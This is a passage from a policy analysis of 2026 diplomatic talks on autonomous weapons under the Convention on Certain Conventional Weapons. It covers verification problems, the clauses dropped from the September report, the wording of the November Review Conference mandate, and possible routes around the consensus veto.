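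A learned system could therefore be held to a numerical standard, but passing a test against that standard would not prove the weapon safe in a particular war. The test would be more useful for ruling weapons out. A recognition system that confuses ambulances with troop carriers in ordinary daylight should not be used in combat, even if its developers and their government consider it sufficiently predictable.

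The mine precedent also shows that precise rules may not satisfy states or keep them from leaving. Many governments thought the 1996 limits too weak, because a mine that destroys itself after 30 days can still kill a child before then. In 1997 they went outside the Convention, with its consensus rule, and adopted a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2025 five parties to that treaty that border Russia gave notice of withdrawal because they felt threatened.

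### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Two munitions that look the same may run different software, and an army can change that software overnight. An inspector who approved the code would therefore know little about how the weapon would behave in an attack a few days later. Governments would also be reluctant to show the code to foreigners, who might find ways to defeat the weapon.

Compliance with existing law is also hard to verify. Nobody can inspect a commander's judgement that civilian harm would not be excessive, but the rule against excessive harm still guides armies that want to comply, and courts can apply it. States can also ban a weapon early and without inspections, as they did in 1995 with lasers designed to blind, which armies had not yet widely fielded. That ban is weak evidence that states would comply with a similar one on autonomous weapons, because armies value these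 much more.

To enforce a ban on weapons that search for targets autonomously in towns, investigators would have to establish both where a munition struck, which witnesses can often see, and that no person had selected the target. They might be able to tell from the wreckage whether a munition had a timer, but they would need its software or logs to tell whether it had kept learning in flight. A perimeter set by a commander would be hardest to check, because only the army knows where it was. Negotiators who worry about cheating therefore have a reason to prefer fixed limits on places and times, although these fit individual missions less well.

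### What the September report kept and lost

Early drafts of the 2026 elements contained several of these rules. The table compares them with the report that the Group adopted on 4 September.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Using weapons with effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibited in July | Apparently kept in paragraph 32 |
| Human judgement and control | Required, with practical measures | Kept, but Panama missed some practical guidance |
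| Legal review of new weapons | Included | Kept |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Included | Dropped |
| Predictable and reliable functioning | Included | Reportedly dropped |
| Limits on a system changing its own mission parameters | Included in December 2025 | Missing, according to France |
| Restriction to military objectives by nature | Included in December 2025 | Dropped before July |
| Manufacture and transfer of weapons nobody can use lawfully | Included | Dropped on 3 September |
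| Ban on targeting people | Not in the July draft | Not included |

What happened to paragraph 32 has to be inferred from Turkey's statement just before the adoption, which, according to the United Nations transcript, listed it among the paragraphs that use "must". Two days earlier, the United States had objected that existing prohibitions already cover the case. This objection makes most sense as a worry about interpretation. Lawyers usually assume that each paragraph of a text adds something, so they might find a duty in this one that nobody meant to create.

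Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a press account in which anonymous sources said that American and Russian diplomats had the wording on predictability and reliability deleted during the last 15 hours of negotiation. This fits the Chair's later summary, which left those terms out.

Dropping the paragraph on manufacture and transfer leaves an odd gap, because a government could accept that any use of a certain weapon is unlawful and still build, store and sell it. India had reservations about extending prohibitions this far, but it is already a party to two of the Convention's protocols that restrict transfer. The protocol on blinding lasers forbids their transfer, and Amended Protocol II forbids the transfer of mines whose use it prohibits.

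Austria told the preparatory session for the Review Conference that the result was well below its expectations. According to the United Nations transcript, it blamed a few delegations that had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central to a future instrument. Panama said the gaps included protections for victims and ethical considerations. All three still wanted to negotiate on the basis of the report, and Human Rights Watch also considered it sufficient for negotiations. The report kept a shared structure for a treaty but lost most of the precise measures that would have made the treaty demanding.

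### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several rival proposals. On 22 October a group of 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The Ireland-led group proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading the push for a treaty within one year. Another proposal, which had majority support early in the week, allowed more time, until 2028.

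*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing other news outlets, reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, although both had joined the October call.

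Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers, and Stanciuc reports that Russia kept observers out, including the European Union. Delegations continued the talks in informal meetings to get around the Russian veto.

Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording of the mandate changed over the last two days. Løvold favours a treaty, but describes the changes in specific terms.

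1. By Thursday evening, the proposal to negotiate a protocol had acquired alternatives in square brackets. Delegations could "consider and formulate" instead of negotiating, and produce an "instrument or instruments" instead of a protocol.
2. On Friday afternoon, a new text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, and develop new rules "where appropriate".
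3. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two in the morning, the text said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions.
5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

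Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. According to a Brazilian diplomat cited by Stanciuc, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the agreement on Saturday 21 November. It gives a group of governmental experts until 2028 to report on an instrument under humanitarian law, and leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

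The change of verb probably matters less than the headlines suggested. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. The new mandate on autonomous weapons does not call for a convention, and without the words "prohibitions and restrictions" a government can argue that a collection of good practices would fulfil it.

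The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, so the ministry had reason to present the result favourably. The ministry is right that the task has moved from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome. Løvold complains that the mandate gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules, but the Convention's consensus rule had already given them one.

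### Majorities and routes around the veto

The published figures for support measure different things. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that want a treaty in principle, including some that are not parties to the Convention. According to the Swiss report that Ziegler quotes, nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of binding negotiations around the conference. By August, 66 of the Convention's parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text.

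The General Assembly decides by majority. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to support completing the elements with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI in 2025, after supporting it in 2024. These resolutions show most governments' positions but create no obligations.

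States could also use Article 8 of the Convention, which Panama mentioned in September. Under this article, a party proposes a new protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the majority at 65 of the 128 parties. The 66 that were ready to negotiate would be just enough if all of them supported this route, which is doubtful after the concessions of November. Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt any protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that they can still veto the protocol.

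A treaty outside the Convention would avoid the veto. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against moving the talks on autonomous weapons elsewhere, saying that the major military powers might not join a separate process and that it could lead to competing sets of rules.

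The record of the mine ban supports both sides of this argument. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty, but its forces hardly used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and it tightened its policy on them several times. In November 2024, as Russian troops advanced, it approved sending such mines to Ukraine.
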